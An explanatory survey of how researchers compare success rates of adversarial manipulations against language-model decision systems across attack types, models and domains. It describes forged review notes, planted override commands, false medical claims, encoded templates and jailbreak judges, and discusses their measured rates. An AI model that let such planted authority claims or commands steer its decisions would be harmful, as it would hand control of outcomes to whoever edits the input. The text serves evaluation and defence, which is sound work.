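# How language model failures under adversarial manipulation cluster by attack type, model and decision domain

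## What is compared: attacks, models, domains and success rates

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, answer questions about it or sort it into categories. Companies use these models to make large numbers of small decisions, such as which department should handle a complaint, how urgent a software flaw is, or whether a lawyer needs to see a contract clause. The text often comes from someone with a stake in the decision, who can add words to it. Experiments in 2026 showed that added words can flip a decision even when they add no relevant facts.

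Some kinds of added text cause failures far more often than others, some models fail more often than others, and failure rates differ between fields such as law and customer support. Working out whether attack type, model or field matters most requires comparing these rates, and a careless comparison can produce a pattern that has little to do with any of the three.

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort complaints into six queues, and a customer who wants the fastest queue adds a line claiming that a supervisor has already assigned the case there. Or suppose a supplier drafts a contract and adds a note after a restrictive clause, claiming that reviewers have already classed it as routine. The original complaint and clause are unchanged, so if the model's answer changes, the added text caused it.

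In the preprint *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), who work for the security vendor Enkrypt AI, tested seven models on decisions of this kind. In one case, a scanner had flagged a real credential in public code. For each model, it took 15 to 18 calls to find an added sentence that changed the answer to "placeholder or test", even though the code itself didn't change. One model gave that wrong answer a probability of 0.84.

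Much of the recent evidence concerns decision models, which pick from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) describes the best-known one, Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 for classifying, scoring, routing and verifying. The guide to OpenAI's *Decisions* interface lists similar uses, and Willison (2026) notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* that both products take the same three question types (yes/no, choice and score).

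Birur and colleagues represent a decision model as a function that takes the evidence *x*, a question *q* and a menu of answers *A*, and returns one answer from *A* with probabilities that sum to 1. Operators like this format because software can act on the answer directly and send low-probability cases to a person. The menu guarantees that the answer has a valid form, but not that the evidence determined the choice.

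### What counts as an attack, and what counts as success

A manipulation, or attack, is a change that someone makes to a model's input to get a wrong answer, without changing the correct answer. The last condition matters most, because a model should change its answer if the bank's customer adds a true fact that means the complaint belongs in another queue. *FlipJev* (2026), a study of short texts appended to Jev's input, also requires the added text to leave the correct label unchanged. It assigns attacks that change the content's meaning to a different threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do and wants).

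An attack type is a group of manipulations that change the input in the same way. Examples include false authority, planted commands, irrelevant details and reordered answer options. A decision domain is the field in which the model makes decisions, such as medicine, law, finance or customer support.

Each test case, or item, consists of evidence, a question and a correct answer. Researchers usually attack only clean-correct items, which the model answers correctly before any manipulation, because attacking an item that the model already gets wrong shows nothing. In *Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026), for example, Jev answered 220 of 300 items correctly, but the attack ran on only 216 of them because Jev got the other four wrong when the attack started. This rule gives each model its own set of attacked items. Birur and colleagues could attack 984 combinations of item and wrong answer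 on the newest version of Jev, but 715 on GLiNER2.5, a small open model that answered 65% of the items correctly without manipulation.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked items on which the attack succeeds, under a stated rule for tries and denominator. For attack type *a*, model *m* and domain *d*, with *N* attacked items,

ASR(*a*, *m*, *d*) = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*,

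and each *y* is 1 if the attack succeeded on that item and 0 if it failed.

Two success rates can be calculated with the same formula and still measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that is specific to a population of items, an attacker and a definition of success. They argue that a comparison needs underlying probabilities that it makes sense to compare and sound estimates of both. Researchers have compared an attack that had 392 chances per request with an attack that had one, which the paper likens to the mistake of comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

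NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, calls an attack targeted if the attacker selects the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. On a yes/no question the two are the same. With six queues they can differ, because moving a complaint from the third-fastest queue to the slowest counts as untargeted success but gains the customer nothing. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports both success rates for one attack type, flawed reasoning in favour of a wrong answer, which flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct decisions and reached the attacker's chosen answer on 71.0%. Birur and colleagues count only targeted success and take every wrong answer in turn as the target, so a six-answer item yields five attacks and their 240 items yield 990.

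The attacks compared here are not jailbreaks, which are the subject of much of the published work on attacking language models. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content that its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. NIST makes the same distinction. For predictive systems, it defines an integrity violation as forcing the system to make predictions that serve the adversary, and it describes attempts to get around protections against misuse separately.

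The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, while the attacker in a manipulated decision is often a third party. Scoring a jailbreak requires a judge (a person, a program or another model) to read the response and decide whether it is harmful, whereas a manipulated decision can be compared with a known correct answer. A good record of refusing harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a forged note in a contract. Jailbreak studies are still useful for studying wrong decisions, but mainly for their lessons about measurement.

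### An invented table

Results belong in a three-way table with one cell for each combination of attack type, model and domain. The smallest such table has two of each. The numbers below are invented for a case where every cell has the same number of items and both attacks had the same opportunities to succeed.

| | Model M, medicine | Model M, finance | Model N, medicine | Model N, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
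| Attack A | 60% | 64% | 50% | 54% |
| Attack B | 10% | 14% | 8% | 12% |

Attack A succeeds on 57% of items on average and attack B on 11%, a difference of 46 points. The average success rate is 37% against model M and 31% against model N, a difference of 6 points. It is 36% in finance and 32% in medicine, a difference of 4 points. Each difference is a main effect, which is the change in the success rate when one factor changes, averaged over every combination of the other two. In this table, the attack type affects the success rate far more than the model or the domain does.

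Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Under attack A, model M fails 10 percentage points more often than model N in both domains, but under attack B the gap is 2 points. The difference between the models therefore depends on the attack, and the 6-point main effect is an average that doesn't match the gap under either attack. The failure rate is 4 points higher in finance than in medicine for both models and under both attacks, so domain doesn't interact with model or attack when measured in percentage points.

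That last statement holds only in percentage points. In relative terms, moving from medicine to finance raises attack A's success rate by 7 or 8 percent and attack B's by 40 or 50 percent, so attack and domain do interact. The interaction between attack and model nearly disappears, because model M fails about 1.2 times as often as model N under either attack. A claim that two factors interact should therefore state whether it refers to percentage points or relative changes.

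The interaction in the invented table is mild, since model M is the weaker model everywhere, but real interactions can reverse the order of the models. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, tested 13 models as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. They put the same malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description, and counted an attack as successful when the agent carried out the attacker's task. Averaged over all the models, the success rates for the two places differed by only 6 points (37.5% against 31.5%), but the difference was much larger for some models. Moving the text from the tool's output to its description raised the success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

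Main effects also depend on which attacks and models are compared. If attack B were a weak example of its type, or had fewer tries, the 46-point difference would partly reflect that. If models M and N were successive versions of one product, a 6-point gap between them would be weak evidence of how much models differ in general. *JevAdvBench* tested only Jev, and the share of flipped decisions ranged from 2.4% when the attacker reordered the options to 77.2% for flawed reasoning. Birur and colleagues ran one search method against seven models and found targeted success rates between 31.6% and 99.4%. Both ranges are around 70 points wide, but they come from different items and definitions of success, so they can't show whether attack type or model matters more. A single study would have to vary both to answer that.

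### Two meanings of "failures cluster"

"Failures cluster" can mean that failure rates are high in some parts of the table, as they are under attack A in the invented one. It can also mean that models, attacks or domains fall into groups with similar patterns of failure, whatever their average rates.

A third invented model, P, shows how much grouping models by average can differ from grouping them by pattern. Attack A succeeds against P on 10% of items in medicine and 14% in finance, and attack B succeeds on 60% and 64%. P's average is 37%, the same as M's, so a ranking by average would put the two side by side. By pattern, M belongs with N, because both fail under A and mostly withstand B, while P does the opposite. A defence built against attack A would help M and N a lot and P very little.

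Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks on small language models, with at most a billion parameters, in the preprint *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. For each of 25 collections of training text, they took three models whose pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values and the order of the text. They then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A model's vulnerability profile is the list of its failure rates on each prompt.

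The choice of training text accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke (49%, with a wide interval of 12% to 70%), but it had much less to do with which prompts broke them. Profiles of which prompts broke each model correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run. The correlation fell to 0.811 for different runs on the same text, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the text also differed. So a factor can matter a good deal for clustering by failure rate and hardly at all for clustering by which prompts cause failures, and a study that reports only average rates can't measure the latter.

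Even the lowest of these correlations is high, partly because all the models tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests and to break under the strongest jailbreak templates. Similarly, the profiles of M and N in the invented table correlate almost perfectly, mostly because attack A succeeds more often than attack B on both. Chang and colleagues removed these main effects on a subset of prompts that combined known templates with known requests. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, subtracted both estimates, and compared what remained. The extra correlation associated with a shared pretraining run rose from 0.210 to 0.525.

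### The order of a sound comparison

An early mistake in a comparison can create a cluster that no later calculation will remove, so the order of the steps matters.

1. Decide what counts as an induced error, and check that the correct answer really has stayed the same.
2. Choose the manipulations so that each attack type has a fair representative.
3. Give every attack the same strength, in tries and in access to the model's responses.
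4. Compare models, allowing for the different items that each answers correctly at the start.
5. Compare decision domains, and separate the field itself from the length of the answer menu and the kind of text in it.
6. Find the items that occur in more than one test set or under several attacks, since they are not independent evidence.
7. Test for clustering in the sense that the claim intends, and for interactions before trusting an average.
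8. Limit the conclusion to the attacks, models and domains that the evidence covers.

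## Deciding what counts as an induced error

A changed decision isn't always an induced error. The added text may contain a fact that makes the new answer right, the model may have been wrong or giving inconsistent answers before the attack, or the person or program scoring the result may make a mistake. Cases wrongly counted as induced errors are rarely spread evenly across attacks, models and domains, so they can create false clusters as well as inflate the error count.

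### Whether the original answer is still correct

If a bank customer adds a true fact that means the complaint belongs in a different queue, the model is right to change its answer. A researcher who counts every changed decision as a successful attack would wrongly count this one. Whether the customer is telling the truth is a separate problem, which the model can't settle from the text.

In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang propose a way to exclude such cases. They treat the correct decision as the result of applying a rule *R*, which the question fixes, to the facts *F* of the case. An outsider's comment that adds no new fact changes neither *R* nor *F*, so if the model was right before the comment, any different answer afterward is wrong, and nobody has to judge that answer on its merits. A new fact is a claim about the particular case that the record neither states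 nor strictly entails. The comment may still include general knowledge and new interpretations of the record.

The LEVER attack uses a language model to write short comments, which are shown to the tested model and labelled as external. The comments reinterpret a fact in the record, add a step of reasoning, reframe the question's criterion, or argue that a wrong answer has better support. The model that writes the comments is also prompted separately as a verifier, and discards any comment that adds a fact, contradicts the record, alters the question, commands an answer or claims authority. The verifier isn't given the right answer, the attacker's goal or the tested model's responses. In one example, a sarcastic film review calls the film "best enjoyed by frat boys". Two comments interpreting the phrase as praise moved Jev's rating from negative to neutral.

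Some bias remains even when the verifier is blind. The search keeps any comment that works, so if the verifier occasionally misses a new fact, comments containing one are more likely to end up among the successes. Wang, Chi and Jiang therefore had a different model, which took no part in the search, recheck every success.

The test items were yes/no questions, questions about long stories, and ratings of film reviews. LEVER attacked 216 correct Jev decisions and changed 75 of them (34.7%), and 65 of those changes (30.1% of the 216) passed the recheck. These figures count only changes that clear the decision boundary by a set margin. Counting every change raises the 34.7% to 44.9%. On five other models, LEVER succeeded on 47% to 67% of the items that both the model and Jev had answered correctly.

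JevOut, an earlier attack, inserts unlabelled sentences into the record and lets its writer model invent specific facts. It reached its chosen wrong answer on 125 of 221 items (56.6%), but 99 of those successes contained new facts, and only 24 (10.9% of all items) passed the whole check. JevOut therefore had a higher success rate than the other attack before the check but a much lower one after it.

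Some of the other successes may still be induced errors. A new fact means the changed decision could be right, but doesn't guarantee it, and according to Birur and colleagues, JevOut requires its added sentences to preserve the correct answer. JevOut's true rate of induced errors on these items could be anywhere from 10.9% to 56.6%.

A human audit didn't narrow that range. Two graduate students reviewed 30 randomly chosen successes from each attack without knowing which attack had produced them. Both students flagged a new fact in 17 of JevOut's 30 and in none of LEVER's. They agreed closely on this, with a kappa of 0.78 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On whether the added text changed the correct decision, they agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08, rising to 0.14 after they repeated the task with clearer instructions. Kappa can be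 low partly because one answer is much more common than the other, but the contrast is still a good practical reason to test for added facts rather than ask people whether the correct decision has changed.

The claim that the rule stays fixed is the weaker part of the argument. A comment that reframes the criterion tells the model how to interpret the question, for instance by ordinary usage instead of strictly. If the question left this open, one could object that the comment changed the question, or that the original answer was never the only correct one. Reframing was LEVER's most effective kind of comment and accounted for 62% of the successes that needed a single comment. But when Wang, Chi and Jiang removed it, successes on 58 items fell from 20 to 15, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of LEVER's success therefore does not depend on comments open to this objection.

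Forbidding new facts works for added comments, but not for attacks that edit the evidence by misspelling words, swapping synonyms or rephrasing sentences. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu et al., 2026) tested such edits by giving the altered item to two other language models, neither of which saw the correct answer. An edit passed only if both models still arrived at that answer. The pool held 10,093 altered versions of 1,332 items, all built against Jev and then replayed on five other models. The check cut Jev's failure rate from 69.7% to 36.6% and changed the ranking of the models. Bosun, a small open model, had the lowest failure rate of the six before the check (38.9%) and the second highest after it (22.5%).

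The check changed the comparison between tasks even more. Before it, Jev looked about equally fragile at picking a relevant passage (98.0%) and at judging the sentiment of film reviews (93.9%). Afterwards, the rates were 20.4% for passages and 73.5% for reviews. The passage task tests negation, where a small edit can reverse which passage is right, so many of the apparent failures were probably correct answers to the edited input. The checked rates may be too low, however, because the check also excludes successful attacks that leave the right answer unchanged but mislead the checking models too.

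Forged authority is harder to classify. Birur and colleagues let the attacker claim that someone has already made the decision, but LEVER's verifier would reject such a claim. They reason that a person reading the altered record would still give the original answer, because all the original evidence remains. Their reasoning is convincing for a contract clause, whose type depends on its wording, but less convincing for a customer complaint, because a supervisor may know something that the record doesn't contain.

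Errors caused by falsified evidence should be counted separately. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), a study of four decision models, separates attacks that insert a false conclusion from attacks that falsify the evidence. False conclusions worked better as tasks got harder, while false evidence worked best on easier tasks, where the models calculated accurately from the false premises. Such a model has reasoned correctly, and its answer is wrong only when compared with facts it was never given. Combining the two counts would mix a weakness of the model with a weakness of whatever system let the false evidence in.

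### Which items enter the denominator

Counting only clean-correct items makes the comparison between models fairer because it excludes errors they make without an attack. If Birur and colleagues had attacked all 240 items and counted every wrong answer, those errors alone would have produced an attack "success rate" of 35% for GLiNER2.5 and less than 10% for each of the other six models.

The rule also gives each model a different set of items, and the difference isn't random. If a model gets a third of the items wrong, the ones left are probably easier. If easy items are also harder to flip, the model will look more resistant to attack than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because a weak model may get some items right by luck or by a narrow margin, and such answers flip easily.

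Wang, Chi and Jiang's results are weak evidence that a model's decisions are harder to flip on items that another model also answers correctly. When Jev was paired with each of four less accurate models, LEVER flipped 28% to 31% of Jev's decisions on the items both models answered correctly, compared with 34.7% on all the items attacked. Each comparison uses fewer than 90 items, so the difference could be due to chance. Restricting a comparison to these shared items tests both models on the same items, but it excludes the items on which their abilities differ.

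A model's accuracy also affects which summary measure makes it look bad. The table gives results from Birur and colleagues for five of their seven models. Accuracy under attack counts an item only if the model answers it correctly and the attacker can't make it give any of the wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Targeted success rate | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
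| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 59.6 |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 8.7% | 86.7 |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 8.3% | 82.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 1.7% | 93.3 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% | 65.0 |

GLiNER2.5 is the most vulnerable of the five models by success rate but the second least vulnerable by points lost, because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its order with gpt-6-luna also reverses if the denominator is every combination of item and wrong answer, including those where the model was wrong from the start. The attack turned a correct answer into the chosen wrong one in about 72% of the 990 combinations for GLiNER2.5 and about 85% for gpt-6-luna. The success rate on items the model answered correctly before the attack measures how easily a correct answer can be changed, while the share of all combinations measures how much correct work an attacker can destroy.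 Anyone claiming that one model is more robust should state which measure they mean. Birur and colleagues caution that GLiNER2.5's low accuracy limits comparison with the other models.

An attack's measured success rate depends as much on the unit of counting as on the set of items. For JEV 1.14, the attack succeeded on 31.6% of combinations of item and wrong answer. Among the items that the model had answered correctly, it could force at least one wrong answer on about 60% and each of the wrong answers on 20%. Lan and colleagues distinguish the share of altered versions that succeed from the share of items on which any version succeeds. The share of items rises with the number of versions, which is one reason to match the number of tries before comparing attacks.

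Finally, an error is induced only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. Hosted models can give different answers to the same request, so testing each item only once without the attack may leave some in the denominator that the model doesn't reliably get right. Wang, Chi and Jiang asked Jev the same questions again with no added text, and 1.4% of its correct answers changed. They also repeated each of LEVER's 75 successful inputs five times, and 72 produced the wrong answer every time. This much variation can't explain a success rate of 34.7%, but it would matter for an attack that succeeds on 2% or 3% of items.

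### Who judges success

Deciding whether an added comment contains a new fact requires a judge, as scoring a jailbreak does. Chouldechova and colleagues show how judges' mistakes affect the measured success rate.

Two numbers describe the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is *α*, then

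expected measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Suppose an attack really succeeds on half of its attempts against two models, so *α* = 0.5 for both. On the first model's responses the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, and on the second model's responses a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16. Its accuracy is 80% in both cases, since (0.90 + 0.70) / 2 and (0.76 + 0.84) / 2 both equal 0.80. The expected measured rates are

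0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for the first model, and

0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for the second.

The models appear to differ by 14 percentage points even though they don't differ at all. Reporting that the judge is 80% accurate on each model wouldn't reveal the problem.

A judge distorts comparisons between models less if its error rates are the same everywhere. The measured gap between two models then equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With the first pair of error rates, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 12, but the models would still be ranked correctly. When successes are rare, however, the judge can greatly overstate their rate, because nearly all the cases are failures that it can misclassify as successes. If the true rate were 2%, even the judge with an FPR of 0.16 would report about 17%.

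Judges make different errors on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harmful output but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also suggest that attacks which append strings of nonsense may cause rambling responses that judges wrongly count as successes. Errors that depend on the attack can create a cluster by themselves, as the section on testing for clusters describes.

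Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the choice of judge can change the reported success rate. They ran eight jailbreak attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the responses with three judges. Keyword matching counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimates how risky a response is. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, is instructed to check whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table shows success rates averaged over the three models.

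| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Request inside nested fiction | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone commit a crime. Compared with the Qwen3 judge, the classifier gives translation a much higher rate and nested fiction a much lower one, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient.

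In this experiment, the choice of judge could change which attack type looked most dangerous, but the order of the three models was the same under every judge. Vicuna-7B failed most often, followed by Qwen3-8B and then Llama 2-7B. This consistency may not hold in other comparisons, because the experiment included only three models and one was much weaker than the others.

Some of the disagreement among the three judges comes from different definitions of success rather than mistakes, since a response that doesn't refuse can still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check any of the judges against independent human labels, so their results can't show which one is right. The judges also used different methods to choose among several responses to the same request. Some attacks got more tries than others, and the researchers didn't repeat the whole experiment or claim statistical significance.

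*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published evaluators with human labels on two collections of responses. Five of the six rely on a general language model, and Mu gave all five the same one, so differences between them came from their procedures. JADES, which splits a harmful request into parts and scores the response on each, agreed with the human labels most often, at 92.3% on one collection and 95.2% on the other. Its false positive rates were 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, whose instructions Nguyen and colleagues used for their Qwen3 judge, came second at 89.5% and 93.0%. Evaluators that ask for one overall verdict, such as JailbreakBench's, did worse.

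An evaluator can match most human labels and still count many false successes. In the collection with no refusals, people had labelled 73 of 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's evaluator matched 85.5% of all the labels, but only 64.7% of the responses it classed as successful were. These figures imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. Its overall success rate of 26% is close to the true 22% only because the two kinds of error partly cancel, and they may not cancel within each attack type.

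Mu's comparison makes the Qwen3 judge more credible than keyword matching, but it doesn't validate that judge. Nguyen and colleagues used a different underlying model, and Mu's collections contain only English, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the judges handles the translation attack. Mu is also a single independent researcher, and each collection came from a team that had designed one of the six evaluators. JADES did best on both collections, including the one its designers didn't build, so its lead is unlikely to come from being tested on their own data.

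Even a perfect judge can't correct for requests that are wrongly labeled as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy in question, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

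### What to record so that others can recount

Readers need records of individual items and attempts, not just a percentage, to change the denominator, apply a stricter test for new facts or replace the judge. The list below adapts the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues and of Chouldechova and colleagues to decisions with a known correct answer.

- For each item, the original evidence, the question, the full menu of answers, the correct answer and its source.
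- The model version and settings, and the model's answer to the unaltered item, preferably from several calls. This includes items that it got wrong, since a reader needs them to find the items that two models share.
- The complete altered input for every attempt, with the attack type, any target answer, and the model's answer and probabilities. Failed calls and unsuccessful attempts belong here too, along with the rule for stopping.
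- The test that the researchers used to establish that the correct answer hadn't changed, its result for each success, and what the person or model applying it could see.
- The judge's version, instructions, raw scores and threshold, and which responses it scored. If the same judge also guided the attack, the record should note that, because the search may have learned to please the judge.
- Human labels for a sample that includes apparent failures as well as successes, with the judge's TPR and FPR given separately for each model and attack type. With these, a reader can estimate the true rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). In the example with equal accuracy, this turns both 60% and 46% back into 50%.

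## Choosing the manipulations: which types cause the most errors

Text that presents a wrong answer as an established fact, a rule or a finished decision changes a model's answer far more often than substituting a synonym or reordering the options does. The ranking among the stronger types is less certain. Planted commands, the best-known type, flip from 0% to 92% of Jev's correct decisions, depending on how researchers write them and which decisions they attack.

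### A working classification

The table sorts manipulations by what the attacker changes. Its last column is conjecture, because the studies compared here observe only the models' inputs and outputs.

| Attack type | What the attacker changes | How it might mislead a model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and order | Misspells or rephrases the evidence, or reorders the answer options | The model may rely on particular words or positions that often go with an answer |
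| Irrelevant detail | Adds background that has no bearing on the question | The model may associate the detail with a wrong answer |
| Third party's opinion | Adds that someone believes or wants a particular answer | The model may count the opinion as evidence, or tend to agree with people |
| Flawed argument | Adds reasoning that leads to a wrong answer | The model may accept the conclusion without checking the steps |
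| False authority or earlier decision | Attributes the wrong answer to a guideline, an official or a completed review | Real records contain such notes, and the notes are usually right |
| Corrupted rule | Invents an exception, or moves a threshold that decides the case | The model may apply the false rule correctly |
| Planted command | Tells the model which answer to return | The model may not separate the text it should judge from the instructions it should follow |

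Attackers can combine these types. A forged note in a bank complaint might claim that a supervisor has assigned the case to the fastest queue, and also order the model to confirm the assignment. If the note works, researchers can't tell from that result whether the claim or the order was responsible. To find out, they have to change one part at a time and keep the items the same.

### What a false claim states, and who appears to state it

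*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) varied the content of false medical claims and their apparent source, such as a hospital protocol, a patient or no named source. The study tested seven models on 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Four of the models ran at two levels of reasoning effort, making 11 configurations. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct answer to any wrong one.

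A language model wrote a false sentence supporting each wrong answer, and the researchers used these sentences in two ways. In focused injection, the tested model receives one of the false sentences. In all-option injection, it receives all of them, plus a true sentence about the correct answer.

Focused injection changed 51.5% of correct answers on average, and all-option injection changed 18.7%. But average accuracy fell only from 71.1% without added text to 70.5% with a sentence for every option, because the true sentence also helped the models answer questions they had previously got wrong.

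The next table gives success rates averaged over the 11 configurations. Each false sentence has a source and a content type, so it counts once in the first three rows and once in the last five. An invented exception is a made-up reason to depart from the usual treatment, and a spurious anchor is a striking but irrelevant detail.

| Source or content of the false claim | Focused injection | All-option injection |
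|---|---|---|
| Source: guideline, discharge note or protocol | 69.5% | 23.6% |
| Source: none given | 65.2% | 23.0% |
| Source: the patient | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| Content: invented exception | 64.1% | 23.8% |
| Content: corrupted threshold | 60.9% | 23.4% |
| Content: reversed relationship or sequence | 53.4% | 17.1% |
| Content: reinterpreted symptom or other cue | 50.4% | 18.5% |
| Content: spurious anchor | 20.9% | 8.4% |

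Attributing a claim to an official source raised the success rate by only 4 points over giving no source. In three configurations (GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at both levels), the unsourced claim worked better. Attributing the claim to the patient cut the success rate by more than two thirds. The models may accept a confident medical statement by default and discount it only when the text gives them a reason to, but this is conjecture.

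The gap between patients and authorities doesn't come from which questions each source happened to get. Zhou and colleagues first sampled one source for each question, then retested three models on 600 questions using the other two sources as well. Patient claims still succeeded 28 to 72 points less often than official ones on these models.

The comparison by content is weaker because each question received only one type of false content, chosen to suit it. Invented exceptions can only be used in questions about treatment, corrupted thresholds in questions that include a measurement, and spurious anchors in case descriptions long enough to hide a detail. The rates for different content types therefore come from different kinds of question.

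More than half of the spurious anchors come from the collection of exam questions with the lowest average success rate, 46.4%. But the other three large collections have rates between 48.8% and 57.6%, and these differences are too small to explain why invented exceptions succeed 43 points more often than spurious anchors. The gap could also arise because some kinds of content were paired with patient claims more often than others. This is harder to rule out, because the published instructions for choosing a content type list the source among the inputs.

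The false sentences may also have changed the correct answer in some cases. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 items and found that the original answer was still clearly correct in 75 (84.3%). They judged the added claim clearly false in 65 (73.0%). If the doubtful cases are mostly invented exceptions and thresholds, which concern the rule that decides the question, then the gap between those two types and spurious anchors is partly an artefact. Some of the sentences also add facts about the individual patient, so the LEVER attack's check would reject them.

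The overall results depend little on which model wrote the sentences. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini-3-flash as the writer for 600 questions, the success rates on three tested models changed by less than 6 points.

### A claimed decision against a bare command

The attacker in the medical study states something false about medicine, while the attacker in the study by Birur and colleagues claims only that the decision has already been made.

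Their 240 items come from 16 tasks with 15 items each, in seven domains: engineering, trust and safety, customer support, sales, finance, law and product releases. The menus have two to nine answers, and each pairing of an item with a wrong answer is a separate attack. The added text always goes at the end of the one field that an outsider could plausibly write, such as the complaint, the contract clause or the code.

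Before their searched attack, Birur and colleagues tried fixed templates, which change only in the target answer and a phrase naming the relevant authority. Each attempt took one call. The three templates were:

- a bare command to ignore the question's criteria and choose the target;
- a review note claiming that the target has already been approved, followed by a command to return it;
- a forged result from the classification software, followed by a command to reuse it.

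On gpt-6-luna, the bare command succeeded on 1.2% of the pairs that started from a correct decision, and the review note succeeded on 68.2%. The preprint's headline figure, that claiming an earlier decision works up to 57 times as often as a command, comes from these two rates. The ratio is imprecise because 1.2% is about 11 successes, and a few more or fewer could have changed the ratio to 40 or 80. The difference of 67 percentage points is more informative. On JEV 1.13, the difference was 16.7 points, with success rates of about 2% for the command and about 18% for the note.

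Every template contains a command, so the presence of a command can't explain why the review note causes more errors than the bare command. The obvious remaining difference is the note's claim that someone has already decided. If the note had contained only that claim, its higher error rate might have meant that models ignore commands, or that commands make them more likely to resist the manipulation.

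Birur and colleagues describe the command in the two templates as identical, but the printed versions differ. The bare command tells the model to ignore the question's criteria, while the note tells it to treat the note as authoritative. Developers train models to resist orders to ignore criteria, so part of the gap could come from the wording of the command rather than from the added claim. Each template also has only one wording. A stricter test would use four texts (claim only, command only, both and neither), with several wordings of each.

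Their searched attack provides some of the missing evidence, because it builds its text from optional parts and removes any unnecessary ones. The successful texts contained no command in 57% of cases on JEV 1.14, 56% on JEV 1.13 and 48% on gpt-6-luna. Commands are therefore often unnecessary on these three models. The effect of a single claim is less clear, because some of the texts combine several claims.

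Two results suggest that these attacks work through their meaning. Birur and colleagues also sent each template encoded in base64, which turns text into unreadable strings, and with invisible characters inserted between the letters. Base64 lowered the success rate on every model, to between 0.6% and 8.8%. The invisible characters lowered it on every model except JEV 1.14, where they made no difference. If the templates worked merely by disrupting the input, unreadable versions should have worked about as well.

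The other result comes from gpt-6-luna in an ordinary chat interface. When the researchers turned reasoning on, the share of successful searched texts that contained a command fell from 32% to 17%, but the effectiveness of the forged software result rose from 36.1% to 44.8%. Reasoning seems to have helped the model disregard commands but not doubt a plain false record.

Birur and colleagues suggest that decision models accept claims about who has already decided because the records they judge legitimately contain review notes and earlier decisions. Training a model to distrust orders in outside text wouldn't teach it to distrust these claims. They say this explanation fits their data but isn't proven by it.

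### Twelve methods on one set of questions

*JevAdvBench* covers the widest range of manipulation types on a common set of questions. It starts from 862 questions and, for each of 12 attack methods, searches for a version that changes Jev's answer. The number of tries differs between methods. Language models then review the resulting texts and discard any in which the attack may have changed the correct answer. *JevAdvBench* gives the remaining texts unchanged to eight open decision models, without searching for attacks against those models.

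The table gives the share of correct decisions that each method flipped, to any wrong answer.

| Method | Jev | Range over eight open models | Texts that passed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled characters | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% | 73% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% | 69% |
| Rephrased sentence | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% | 93% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 47.5–87.1% | 43% |
| Third party's opinion | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% | 67% |
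| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% | 69% |
| Command to override the task | 92.0% | 52.8–89.7% | 69% |
| Command from a fake administrator | 86.1% | 44.3–87.8% | 89% |
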